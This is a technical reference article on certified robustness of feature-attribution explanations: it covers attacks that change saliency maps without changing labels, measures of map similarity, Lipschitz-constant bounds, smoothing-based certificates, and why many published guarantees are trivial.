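# Trivial bounds in certified explanation robustness: when a worst-case guarantee carries no information

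## What a guarantee about an explanation promises, and when it says nothing

An attribution explains a machine-learning model's decision by scoring how much each input feature, such as a pixel in an image, contributed to the output. A small change to the input can shift these scores a great deal even when the decision stays the same. A certificate is a proven limit on that shift, which holds either for every change up to a stated size or with a stated probability. Researchers have published certificates for attributions since 2019, and several turned out to be correct but uninformative because the limit was at least as large as the greatest possible shift. Such a bound is usually called trivial or vacuous.

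### Four pixels

Take a grey image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A model computes the score 3·max(x₁, x₂) + 2x₃ + x₄ and answers "cat" when the score is above 1. Only the brighter of the first two pixels counts. For the image (0.51, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10) the score is 1.83, so the answer is "cat". (The arithmetic on this image, here and further down, comes from no cited work.)

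The saliency map is the gradient of the score with respect to the input. It measures how fast the score rises as each pixel gets brighter, and here it is (3, 0, 2, 1). Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline image, here all black, to the actual image, then multiplies that average pixel by pixel by the difference between the two images. The result is (1.53, 0, 0.20, 0.10). These numbers add up to the score, 1.83, a property called completeness.

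Dimming the first pixel from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers the score to 1.80, and the answer is still "cat". But the saliency map is now (0, 3, 2, 1) and the integrated gradients are (0, 1.50, 0.20, 0.10), so the first pixel, which accounted for most of the explanation before, now has a value of zero in both.

### Changing the explanation and keeping the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou did this to real networks in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017, published at the AAAI conference in 2019). They took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, all of which the classifier SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. In their main examples, it was 8 brightness levels for each pixel.

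The attack alters an image in 300 small steps. Each step moves every pixel in the direction that makes the new attribution differ more from the old one, then trims any change that exceeds the budget. Among the resulting images that still get the original label, the attack keeps the one whose explanation changed most. The attacker can aim to lower the scores of the top pixels, shift the map's centre of mass, or concentrate the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

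Even random noise changed the maps considerably. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. Perturbations found by search did much more damage. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the same attack on one picture of a flower left 0.1% of the top 1,000, which is one pixel, while the network still classified the picture as "windflower". Chen, Wu and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on changes in the integrated gradients, and the best of these kept 60.1% on that picture. Such training helps, but a better attack may still defeat it, which is why *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these empirical defences from defences with a proof.

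The problem also affects networks newer than those of 2017. *eXIAA* (2025) describes an attack on saliency maps and integrated gradients that works better on a vision transformer than on an older convolutional network. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. On ImageNet, the predicted probabilities moved by at most 0.004, but the intersection of the top-scored image patches before and after the attack was only 0.45 to 0.55 of their union. The attack therefore left roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches in place (own calculation), which makes it much milder than the one on the flower.

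The explanation can change before the label does because a saliency map is a gradient, and a small shift δ of the input changes it by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. In a linear model, H is zero and the map never changes. Ghorbani and colleagues consider a score of the form s(w·x), where s is a curved function, and show that the relative change in each pixel's saliency can grow with the number of pixels, because thousands of tiny changes add up. Every pixel's saliency changes by the same factor in this model, so the ranking stays the same. Reordering the pixels requires a more complex network. They attribute the fragility to the network rather than to the saliency map, which correctly gives the network's slope at both the original and the shifted image.

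### The worst case, and why nobody computes it

An attack that fails proves little, since another might succeed. The quantity of interest is the worst case:

maximise D(g(x), g(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here g is the attribution, x the input, δ the perturbation, ‖δ‖ its size and D some measure of how far two attributions differ. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (Wang and Kong, 2023) adds the condition that the predicted label stays the same. A proof may drop that condition, because the maximum is then taken over more perturbations and cannot decrease, so any upper bound on it also holds for attacks that keep the label.

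For a deep network, nobody knows how to find this maximum reliably. The function being maximized has many local maxima, so a search can settle on one and miss a higher one elsewhere. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, call the exact answer "likely intractable". Wang and Kong (2023) replace the attribution with a linear approximation around x, but with a separate budget for each pixel, this still leaves a quadratic problem over a box. Such problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them in reasonable time as the number of pixels grows.

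So researchers bound the maximum from below and above instead. The worst case is at least as bad as what any successful attack achieves, and at most as bad as the limit a certificate proves.

A certificate guarantees only stability. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this point for labels with a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, so that every answer has a certificate but none carries information. Similarly, an attribution that gives every pixel the same score, whatever the image, has a worst-case change of zero, which is the strongest possible bound, yet it explains nothing. A trivial bound, by contrast, adds nothing to an attribution map that may itself be excellent.

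### Averaging over noisy copies

Many of the certificates rest on smoothing. In place of the attribution at x, one takes the average of the attributions at many noisy copies of x:

h(x) = E[g(x + η)]

where η is random noise and E stands for the average over it. With bell-curve noise and a gradient for g, this is essentially SmoothGrad, a method from 2017 for making saliency maps less grainy.

Smoothing steadies the map because the averages at nearby inputs share many of the same attributions. This is easiest to see with noise that fills a ball evenly, as in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024). The average at x covers a ball around x, and the average at x + δ covers an equal ball around x + δ. Attributions from the overlap enter both averages and cancel when one is subtracted from the other, so only the two crescents outside the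 overlap can make a difference. In an image with many thousands of pixels, the crescents take up a much larger share of each ball than a drawing on paper suggests. The same argument applies to Gaussian noise, which has no sharp edge, because most of the weight is common to both averages if the shift is small compared with the noise.

On the four-pixel image, bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel turns the saliency map (3, 0, 2, 1) into about (1.58, 1.42, 2, 1). The first two pixels now have similar scores because the second is brighter in some of the noisy copies. After the first pixel dims by 0.02, the smoothed map is (1.42, 1.58, 2, 1). The dimming moves the raw map by a distance of 4.24 and the smoothed map by 0.24.

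Smoothing has drawbacks. The third pixel, which never ranked first in the raw map, now ranks first in both smoothed maps. The certificate covers only the average, so the original attribution is as fragile as before. And because a computer can average only finitely many copies (Levine and colleagues used 8,192), the guarantee holds only with a certain probability, such as 95%.

### Measures of change and their free values

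Whether a bound rules anything out depends on D, the measure used to compare two attributions. Each measure has a trivial bound that any two attributions satisfy by definition, and a value that two unrelated attributions typically reach.

The Euclidean distance between two attribution vectors is the length of their difference. It has no upper limit unless attributions have a maximum length M across all inputs. In that case, two attributions are at most 2M apart, and the distance from an observed attribution to any other is at most M plus the observed attribution's length. Two unrelated signed maps of equal length are about 1.41 times that length apart.

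Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Signed maps can score as low as −1, but many maps contain only absolute values, and two vectors without negative entries cannot score below 0. Taking absolute values also raises the score expected by chance. Two unrelated signed maps score near 0, but two unrelated maps with half-normal entries (absolute values of draws from a bell curve) score about 2/π, or 0.64 (own calculation), because none of their entries are negative. A certified cosine of at least 0.5 between such maps rules out some attributions, but it still allows one that resembles the original less than a random map does.

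Whether a bound is trivial can depend on the lowest value the similarity measure can take. In 2024, Wang and Kong applied an older smoothing certificate to saliency maps and got an upper bound of 1.207 on one minus the cosine similarity, at the smallest budget they tested. They took cosines to lie between 0 and 1, so the bound excludes nothing. For signed maps, whose cosines can be negative, the same bound would still rule out every cosine below −0.207.

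Top-K overlap counts how many of the K highest-scored features two attribution maps share. With n features, the overlap is at least max(0, 2K − n), because two sets of K features must overlap once K exceeds half of n. When K is three quarters of n, any two maps share at least two thirds of their top features. Unrelated maps share about K/n of the top K. For the top 1,000 pixels of a 224-by-224 image that is 2% (own calculation), so the 30% overlap that remained after random noise in the 2017 experiments is still far above chance. The flower image kept only one of its top 1,000 pixels, which is below chance for any image of fewer than a million pixels. An attacker can push the overlap below chance by lowering the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest.

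The figure K/n assumes that an uninformative map scatters its top features evenly, but real maps do not. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, object to the same assumption for the overlap between a map and a doctor's outline of the heart. A network's internal grid gives even an uninformative map some spatial structure, so they ran random maps through the full scoring procedure and measured a chance level of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children. For the same reason, K/n is probably too low for pairs of attributions from one model, and measuring the chance level would be safer than calculating it.

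Kendall's rank correlation measures how consistently two attributions order pairs of features. It is the number of pairs they order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated attributions score about 0. Some papers describe it as the share of pairs in the same order, which gives unrelated attributions a score of about one half. The correlation isn't differentiable because it jumps whenever two features swap places. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, prove that under certain conditions a higher cosine similarity means a higher expected rank correlation, and much of the later work certifies cosine similarity for that reason.

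| Measure | Value without any proof | Two unrelated maps | Four pixels, raw | Four pixels, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | at most M + observed length | about 1.41 × length (signed), 0.85 × length (half-normal) | 4.24 | 0.24 |
| Cosine similarity | at least −1 (signed), 0 (non-negative) | about 0 (signed), 0.64 (half-normal) | 0.36 | 0.997 |
| Top-K overlap | at least max(0, 2K − n) | about K/n of the K | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
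| Kendall's rank correlation | at least −1 | about 0 | −0.67 | 0.67 |

The last two columns compare the map before and after the first pixel dims. Smoothing makes the distance and the cosine nearly perfect, but the top-2 overlap stays at one of two, which is the chance value. The first two pixels are nearly tied after smoothing, so a tiny change still swaps them. A strong guarantee in one measure can therefore come with no useful guarantee in another.

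Comparing maps from different attribution methods gives a sense of what a middling similarity means in practice. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) does this for the same image and network, using Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each map's average, so unrelated maps score 0. The average correlation between methods was 0.48 for one network and 0.22 for another.

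### False, loose and trivial

A bound is false if some perturbation within the budget breaks it. The easiest way to get a false bound is to estimate it by sampling. *FRInGe* (2026) scores stability as the largest change across ten random perturbations, each moving every pixel by at most 0.02; it notes that this only approximates the worst case. Suppose the first of the four pixels were brighter than the second by 0.035. An attacker with that budget could still flip the map by dimming the first pixel and brightening the second. Ten random perturbations would include such a flip only about one time in thirteen, and the rest of the time the map would look stable.

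A true bound can be loose, meaning that it is far from the actual worst case, or trivial, meaning that it rules out no possible outcome. A loose bound can still be useful, but loose bounds are often trivial too. Wang and Kong's 2023 paper gives a limit for per-pixel budgets that includes a factor of √d, where d is the number of input features, and they warn that for large images it "can be trivial but meaningless". The simplest smoothing rule best shows how a loose bound becomes trivial.

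Suppose a shift of the input can replace at most a share q of an average, and no vector in the average is longer than M. The part that stays is the same in the old and new averages, so their difference is the part that arrives minus the part that leaves. Each of these has length at most qM, so the average moves by at most 2qM. Wang and Kong's 2024 proof uses these steps, with the two crescents as the parts that arrive and leave.

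In the four-pixel example, M is 3.74, the length of (3, 0, 2, 1), and a shift of length 0.02 with noise of 0.1 gives a q of 0.08. The rule limits the movement to 0.60, while the true worst case over all shifts of that length is 0.34. The bound is nearly twice the true worst case, but it is still useful because without it two such non-negative maps could be 4.85 apart.

Suppose the observed attribution has length 1 and q is 0.05 (own calculation). If M is 2, the average moves by at most 0.2, so the new attribution can turn by no more than about 12 degrees and the cosine stays above 0.97. If M is 1,000, the bound allows the average to move by 100, so the new attribution can point in any direction, including the opposite one, and any pixel can take any rank. The bound still limits the new length to 101, while the ceiling alone would have allowed 1,000. But people nearly always rescale attributions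 before displaying them, as Levine and colleagues point out, so the bound doesn't rule out any map a viewer might see.

The network may be the same in both cases. Perhaps its attributions never grow longer than 2, and 1,000 is just the best ceiling anyone could prove. The bound is then trivial because it is loose, and a better proof would fix that. In the flower example, an attack left one of the top 1,000 pixels in place, so no true certificate for that map and budget can guarantee more than one. A bound of zero would be trivial but almost exact, and a much better bound would require a different model or a different kind of attribution.

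*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey from July 2026, lists "certifiable attribution" as a direction for future work, with the question of whether one can certify that a map's change is bounded under any perturbation within the budget. The answer to the question as phrased is yes for any attribution whose size is capped at M, because the change never exceeds 2M, but proving a smaller bound is hard.

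The 2qM rule can exclude a direction only if 2qM is smaller than the attribution's observed length. When q is 0.05, the ceiling M must be less than ten times that length. A ceiling proved for a deep network tends to be large because it multiplies from layer to layer, and Wang and Kong (2024) acknowledge that their own guarantee becomes trivial when the ceiling is extremely large.

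## From 2013: how large an attribution can become in theory

For a saliency map, the ceiling M is the model's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the score and the change in the input that caused it. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, state the textbook theorem that this constant equals the length of the longest gradient at any input. In the four-pixel model, both possible gradients have a length of 3.74. A real network has too many different gradients to list, so researchers bound the length of the longest one without finding it.

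### Multiplying layer by layer

The usual bound comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a fixed vector b (the bias), and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU. Take two inputs that differ by r and follow the difference through the layer:

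- Multiplication turns r into Wr. Its length is at most ‖W‖·‖r‖, where ‖W‖, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector.
- Adding b moves both results equally, so the difference stays the same.
- Setting negative numbers to zero never moves two numbers further apart.

One layer therefore stretches a difference by at most ‖W‖. The next layer starts from the stretched difference, so the factors multiply:

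L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

Ten layers that each stretch by at most 3 give 3¹⁰ = 59,049, even if no input has a gradient anywhere near that long.

Szegedy and colleagues list factors from 2.75 to 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, the image classifier that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The product of these factors is about 793,000 (own calculation, without the network's normalization layers). Szegedy and colleagues warn that a large bound doesn't show that a harmful perturbation exists, although a small bound does guarantee that no tiny perturbation can change the output much.

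### Why the product is too large

The product of the layers' stretch factors is an exact bound only if the vector each layer stretches most comes out in the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer triples the horizontal part of a vector and leaves the vertical part alone, and the next triples the vertical part and leaves the horizontal part alone. The product of the factors is 9, but together the two layers stretch every vector by 3. Ten such layers in alternation stretch every vector by 3⁵ = 243, while the product bound is 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If all ten tripled the horizontal part, the bound would be exact.

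In trained networks the directions tend not to line up. Scaman and Virmaux analyze an idealized case in which each matrix stretches one random direction far more than any other. There, every ReLU layer between two matrices divides the attainable stretch by about π. With five matrices, the product is roughly 100 times too high.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, add further causes. One is dead neurons. If a network multiplies a number by 1,000, applies ReLU, multiplies by −1,000 and applies ReLU again, the result is zero for every input, so the true constant is 0, but the product is a million. The product also does not account for biases, which determine whether neurons reach their steepest slopes at the same input.

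Their most awkward example for attributions rescales a neuron in a ReLU network. Dividing the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 doesn't change the network's output for any input. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. Equivalent versions have identical attributions everywhere, but a certificate that takes M from the product could be informative for one and trivial for another.

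### Exact and tighter estimates

In a ReLU network, the gradient depends on which neurons are active. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ patterns, and finding the longest gradient also requires knowing which patterns can occur. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, by showing that a fast method would also solve a known hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) finds the exact constant intractable even for the simplest networks whose output is a convex function of the input.

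There are tighter upper bounds. SeqLip, from Scaman and Virmaux, treats the layers in neighbouring pairs and so accounts for some of the misalignment. LipSDP (2019) uses the fact that a ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, and solves one large optimization problem for the whole network. That problem grows with depth, and later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed. ECLipsE breaks the problem into one small problem per layer. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which turns it into an eigenvalue problem and keeps the same optimal bound.

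*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares many of these methods on random networks with five inputs and a ten-minute limit. SeqLip gave no result even for networks with five layers, and LipSDP's running time rose quickly with network size. The fastest version of ECLipsE finished almost instantly.

The gain in tightness can be modest. For a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, Kuang and colleagues got a product bound of 26.78. ECLipsE lowered it to 17.88 in almost five minutes. Shifting factors between neighbouring layers can inflate the bound without limit, but searching for the best way to shift them gave 21.94 in 31 seconds.

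The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also covers LipMIP and CLEVER. LipMIP computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network over a limited region, but this takes a lot of computation. CLEVER estimates the constant by extrapolating from sampled gradients. It scales well, but a certificate can't use its estimate because it isn't a proven bound.

Smoothing only needs M to hold for the noisy copies that enter the averages, so a limited region would be enough. But these copies are not close to the original image. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 per pixel, a typical copy of a 224-by-224 greyscale image lies about 22 units away, a tenth of the distance from an all-black to an all-white image (own calculation). Kuang and colleagues note that methods for local bounds become uninformative when the region is large.

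### How wide the gap is

Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap on networks small enough to search. Their smallest networks take two inputs, so searching a fine grid over the plane gives a close estimate of the true constant. For the digit networks, they used a random search, which they suspect missed steeper points.

| Network | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest gradient found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two inputs | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
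| 5 layers, two inputs | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 layers, two inputs | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 layers, two inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| 4 layers, handwritten digits | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 10 layers, handwritten digits | 4.5 million | 0.82 million | 108 |
| AlexNet | 36 million | 5.5 million | not measured |

The SeqLip figures for the digit networks and AlexNet are approximations rather than proven bounds, because Scaman and Virmaux kept only the 200 largest stretch factors of each layer. Their AlexNet also had different weights from the 2013 one.

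In the two-input networks, the gap can make a certificate useless. The longest gradients at any point of the dataset were 4.4, 6.8, 5.4 and 10.0 for the four depths. If 5% of the average can be replaced, M must be less than ten times these lengths, so below 44, 68, 54 and 100. The constants from the grid search are well below these limits at every depth. The product bound and SeqLip are below the limit only at four layers, though SeqLip is just above it at five (own calculation). At ten layers, SeqLip is eight times tighter than the product bound but still 25 times too large to be useful.

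Kuang and colleagues cite earlier reports in which the product overshot by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. But looseness doesn't explain the whole gap between a bound and an observed value. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a maximum over local constants about a thousand times larger than an empirically computed constant, and confirms that real perturbations achieve these steep slopes. They are easy to miss because they occur only in a small neighbourhood of each sample. Some of the true ceilings may therefore be much higher than the last column of the table suggests.

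### Ceilings of other attributions

The Lipschitz constant L also limits the length of an integrated-gradients attribution. If every gradient has length at most L, so does their average. The method multiplies this average, pixel by pixel, by the input's difference from the baseline, so the attribution's length is at most L times the largest difference. For pixels between 0 and 1 and a black baseline, no difference exceeds 1, so this bound is at most L. In the four-pixel example, the bound is 0.51 × 3.74 = 1.91, and the actual length is 1.55.

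Smoothing adds noise that can push a pixel outside the range from 0 to 1. If the noise fills a ball of radius r, the largest difference can grow by r. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so smoothed integrated gradients have no finite ceiling of this kind unless one clips the noisy images.

Completeness alone does not limit the length of an attribution vector. It requires integrated gradients to add up to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, which can't exceed 1 for a probability. But the individual scores can be much larger, because positive and negative scores can cancel. For example, scores of +100 and −99.5 add up to 0.5, while the vector's length is about 141.

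A model with outputs between 0 and 1 can produce exactly these scores, as an example constructed for this reference shows. Its output is 100x₁ − 99.5x₂, clipped to between 0 and 1. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, so clipping has no effect. The gradient is therefore (100, −99.5) along the whole line, and the integrated gradients have the same values.

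Completeness would limit the length only if no score were negative, since the length of a non-negative vector can't exceed its sum. In general, it guarantees only that d scores adding up to s have a length of at least |s|/√d. Wang and Kong (2024) mention completeness, but they correctly derive the existence of an upper limit from the bounded gradient.

Other attributions measure how the output changes when features are removed. The simplest, leave-one-out, is the change when one feature is missing. A Shapley value is a weighted average of such changes over all sets of other features that could be present (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023, *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*). If outputs lie between 0 and 1, no change can exceed 1 in size, so each score lies between −1 and 1, and the vector of d scores has length at most √d, however steep the model is.

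For leave-one-out, the upper bound of √d cannot be lowered. A model that outputs 1 only when every feature is present, and 0 otherwise, gives each of the d features a score of 1, so the attribution has a Euclidean norm of exactly √d.

For exact Shapley values, √d is far too loose a bound, because the length of the attribution vector stays below 1.6 for any number of features (own calculation). The proof uses an arbitrary vector a of length 1 and adds up the Shapley values with the entries of a as weights. This sum can be written with one term for each number s of features present. Each term is the average, over all sets of s features, of the model's output for the set times the gap between the mean of a inside the set and the mean of a outside it. Over all sets of one size, the gap averages to zero and has a standard deviation of at most √(d/((d−1)·s·(d−s))). Since outputs lie between 0 and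 1, each term is at most half of that. Adding the terms over all sizes, including the empty and the full set, gives less than π/2, or about 1.57. When a points in the same direction as the attribution vector, the weighted sum equals that vector's length, so the length has the same limit.

This limit holds only for exact values, which require the output for all 2ᵈ sets of features. An estimate from a few random orderings of the features can be longer, though never longer than √d.

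The sharper ceiling matters for models with few features. Suppose the smoothed Shapley values add up to 0.8 because the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The vector they form then has a length of at least 0.8/√d. If 5% of the average can be replaced, a ceiling of 1.6 restricts the direction of every such attribution for up to 24 features, while a ceiling of √d does so only for up to 7 (own calculation). For an image with 50,176 pixels, the minimum length is 0.0036, so neither ceiling guarantees anything in advance.

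A map that marks the K highest-scored features with 1 and the rest with 0 has a length of exactly √K for any network. An average of many such maps can be shorter, but its length stays close to √K if the noisy copies mostly agree on the top features. The drawback is that the map no longer shows how much more one marked feature matters than another.

| Attribution | Ceiling on its length | Length in the cut-off model at (1, 1) |
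|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | L | 141 |
| Integrated gradients | L × largest difference from the baseline | 141 |
| Leave-one-out | √d | 0.71 |
| Shapley values | √d, or 1.6 if exact | 0.79 |
| Mask of the top K features | √K | 1 (K = 1) |

The upper bounds on leave-one-out and Shapley values hold when outputs lie between 0 and 1. This restriction does not limit the size of gradients, since an output can rise from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily short distance.

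### Networks built to have a small constant

One can also build a network for which the simple bound is small, instead of proving a better bound for a finished network. *Parseval Networks* (2017) notes that the constant can grow exponentially with depth, and its method adds a training penalty for weight matrices that depart from orthogonality. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them, so a network with only such matrices and ReLUs has a product bound of 1.

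A penalty only brings the matrices close to orthogonal. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes two stricter approaches. One computes each matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives a stretch of at most 1. The other uses a training procedure that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another. With either approach, the bound holds at every step of training.

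A small constant does not by itself make a certificate informative. Dividing a network's score by 59,049 divides both the constant and every saliency map by 59,049, so the 2qM rule excludes no more directions than before. The certificate improves only if the ceiling falls relative to typical attributions. Orthogonal layers can help because they close much of the gap between the product and the true constant. The ideal case is a signed distance classifier, Brau and colleagues' term for a two-class model whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, so each raw saliency map is as long as the ceiling allows.

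The loss in accuracy varies with the task. Kuang and colleagues trained six kinds of network on handwritten digits with bounds between 10 and 100, and test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79%. One of their methods penalizes the product bound, which tends to make that bound tight. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two simple networks on small colour photographs. Both classified about 45% correctly, but the bound was 15.2 for one and 7,618.8 for the other.

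On ImageNet the constraint lowers accuracy much more. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with a constant of 1 and as many as two billion parameters. Their best model classifies 57.0% of images correctly, and for 41.2% it is both correct and provably stable under perturbations of length 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for perturbations of length 1 reaches 41.0% and 22.4%. Both figures are well above the 18.8% and 14.2% of an earlier design at that length, but ordinary networks passed 85% accuracy years ago.

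Transformers are even harder to bound because an attention layer multiplies parts of its input by each other. Brau and colleagues explain that the layer's slope therefore has no upper limit, so the product bound is infinite unless something else in the network keeps the layer's inputs small. Newhouse and colleagues modified the attention layers and limited every weight matrix. With a bound below 10, their language model predicted 21.2% of next tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. It matched the baseline only when they let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴.

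The bound of 10²⁶⁴ probably reflects the method of calculation more than the model. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. But any certificate that used 10²⁶⁴ as the ceiling for the model's saliency maps would be trivial.

A computed upper bound can also be too low, which is worse because it makes the certificate false. Many programs estimate a matrix's spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until it points in the direction the matrix stretches most. Brau and colleagues point out that this estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant. Gram iteration, a newer method, approaches the norm from above and avoids the problem.

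A raw saliency map can change abruptly even with a correct Lipschitz bound of 1. For example, the function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its gradient jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. The networks of Hu and colleagues contain many such absolute values.

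## 2019 to 2021: the first guarantees for saliency maps come out empty

A raw saliency map is a gradient. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off, and only then can it jump. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) based a certificate on this by calculating how far the input can move, in any direction, before a neuron switches.

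### A radius with no change at all

Each neuron computes a number z from the input and switches where z crosses zero. Inside the current linear piece, z changes at a constant rate, so the distance to the switching point is the size of z divided by the length of its gradient. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances:

r = min over all neurons of |z| / ‖∇z‖

The four-pixel model needs only one ReLU, because max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). For the image (0.51, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10), the ReLU's input z = x₁ − x₂ is 0.01 and its gradient has length 1.41, which gives a radius of 0.007. Any change to the image smaller than that leaves the map at exactly (3, 0, 2, 1).

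The guarantee is as strong as possible inside that radius, but the radius tends to be tiny. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, and the median radius over the 10,000 test images was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the usual 256 brightness levels are 0.0039 apart, so for a typical test image the guarantee covers no other image that an ordinary file could store (own calculation).

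Lee and colleagues also trained networks to have larger linear pieces by penalizing long neuron gradients and values of z close to zero. The median radius rose to 0.0092 at the same accuracy, and to 0.0297 in a network with 97% accuracy. On the same assumption about pixel values, these radii allow one-level changes to 5 and 57 of the 784 pixels, respectively. In the 97% network, some linear pieces contained different digits that look similar, such as a 1 and a 7, and so gave them the same gradient.

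The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the gradient of every neuron. For photographs with about 270,000 colour values, Lee and colleagues searched for nearby images with a different gradient instead of computing the radius. In that search, the special training reduced the median largest change by only 6%.

### A floor under every smoothed score

Levine and colleagues certified the top-K overlap of a smoothed map instead of requiring the map to stay unchanged. Their method works for any network and any attribution with scores between 0 and 1. To get such scores from a gradient, they take absolute values and divide them by the largest, separately for each noisy copy of the input. They call the average of the resulting maps scaled SmoothGrad.

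Let h be the smoothed score of one pixel, σ the standard deviation of the noise and ρ the perturbation budget, measured as the Euclidean length of the change. Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Levine and colleagues extend a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved for class labels, and show that no perturbation within the budget can move Φ⁻¹(h) by more than ρ/σ. In the worst case, one pixel falls by that amount while another rises by it, which gives the floor function:

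L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ)

If L(hᵢ) is at least hⱼ, pixel i scores at least as high as pixel j under every perturbation within the budget. For example, with a budget of 0.03 and noise of 0.2, L(0.5) is 0.38, so no perturbation within the budget can make a pixel that now scores 0.5 score lower than one that now scores 0.38 or less.

The certificate for the top K sorts the scores and looks for the largest i for which the floor of the i-th largest score is at least the (2K − i)-th largest score. At least i of the top K pixels then stay in the top K. The proof is by contradiction:

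- Suppose fewer than i of the original top K remain. Then at least K − i + 1 newcomers have entered.
- All newcomers originally ranked below K, so at least one of them ranked below 2K − i.
- By the floor function, each of the original top i still scores at least as high as that newcomer. All i of them must then be in the new top K as well, which contradicts the assumption.

On the four-pixel image with noise of 0.1, scaled SmoothGrad gives (0.53, 0.47, 0.67, 0.33). For a budget of 0.02, the highest score, 0.67, has a floor of 0.51, above the third-highest score of 0.47. With K = 2, the certificate therefore guarantees that at least one of the top two pixels stays in the top two. Dimming the first pixel by 0.02 leaves exactly one of them there, so the bound is exact in this case.

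The certificate can almost never guarantee all K pixels, because for i = K it compares the K-th largest score with itself, and the floor function lowers every score strictly between 0 and 1.

### Too few noisy copies

The formula assumes exact averages, but a computer only has estimates. With q noisy copies and n scores, all estimates are within c of the exact averages with probability p, where

c = √( ln(2n / (1 − p)) / 2q )

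To be safe, the certificate subtracts c from the higher score and adds c to the lower one. It can therefore guarantee their order only if they differ by more than 2c, however small the perturbation is.

The SmoothGrad paper recommended 50 copies. A standard ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each). For an image of this size and 50 copies, Levine and colleagues get c = 0.395 at 95% confidence, so two scores have to differ by 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they call far too large for practical use. Fifty copies are too few even for the four-pixel image, where c is 0.23 and the certificate drops from one pixel to none (own calculation).

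The number of copies affects c more than the size of the image does, since n enters only through its logarithm. Going from four numbers to 150,528 less than doubles c. Levine and colleagues raised the number of copies to 8,192, which brought c down to 0.031 and the necessary difference to 0.062. A single map then takes 8,192 gradient computations, and halving c again would take four times as many.

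The guarantee compares the map computed from the observed image with the exact average at the altered image, which nobody can compute. Levine and colleagues suggest reading it in reverse, as a guarantee that if someone has already tampered with the observed image, the computed map still resembles the ideal map of the untouched image.

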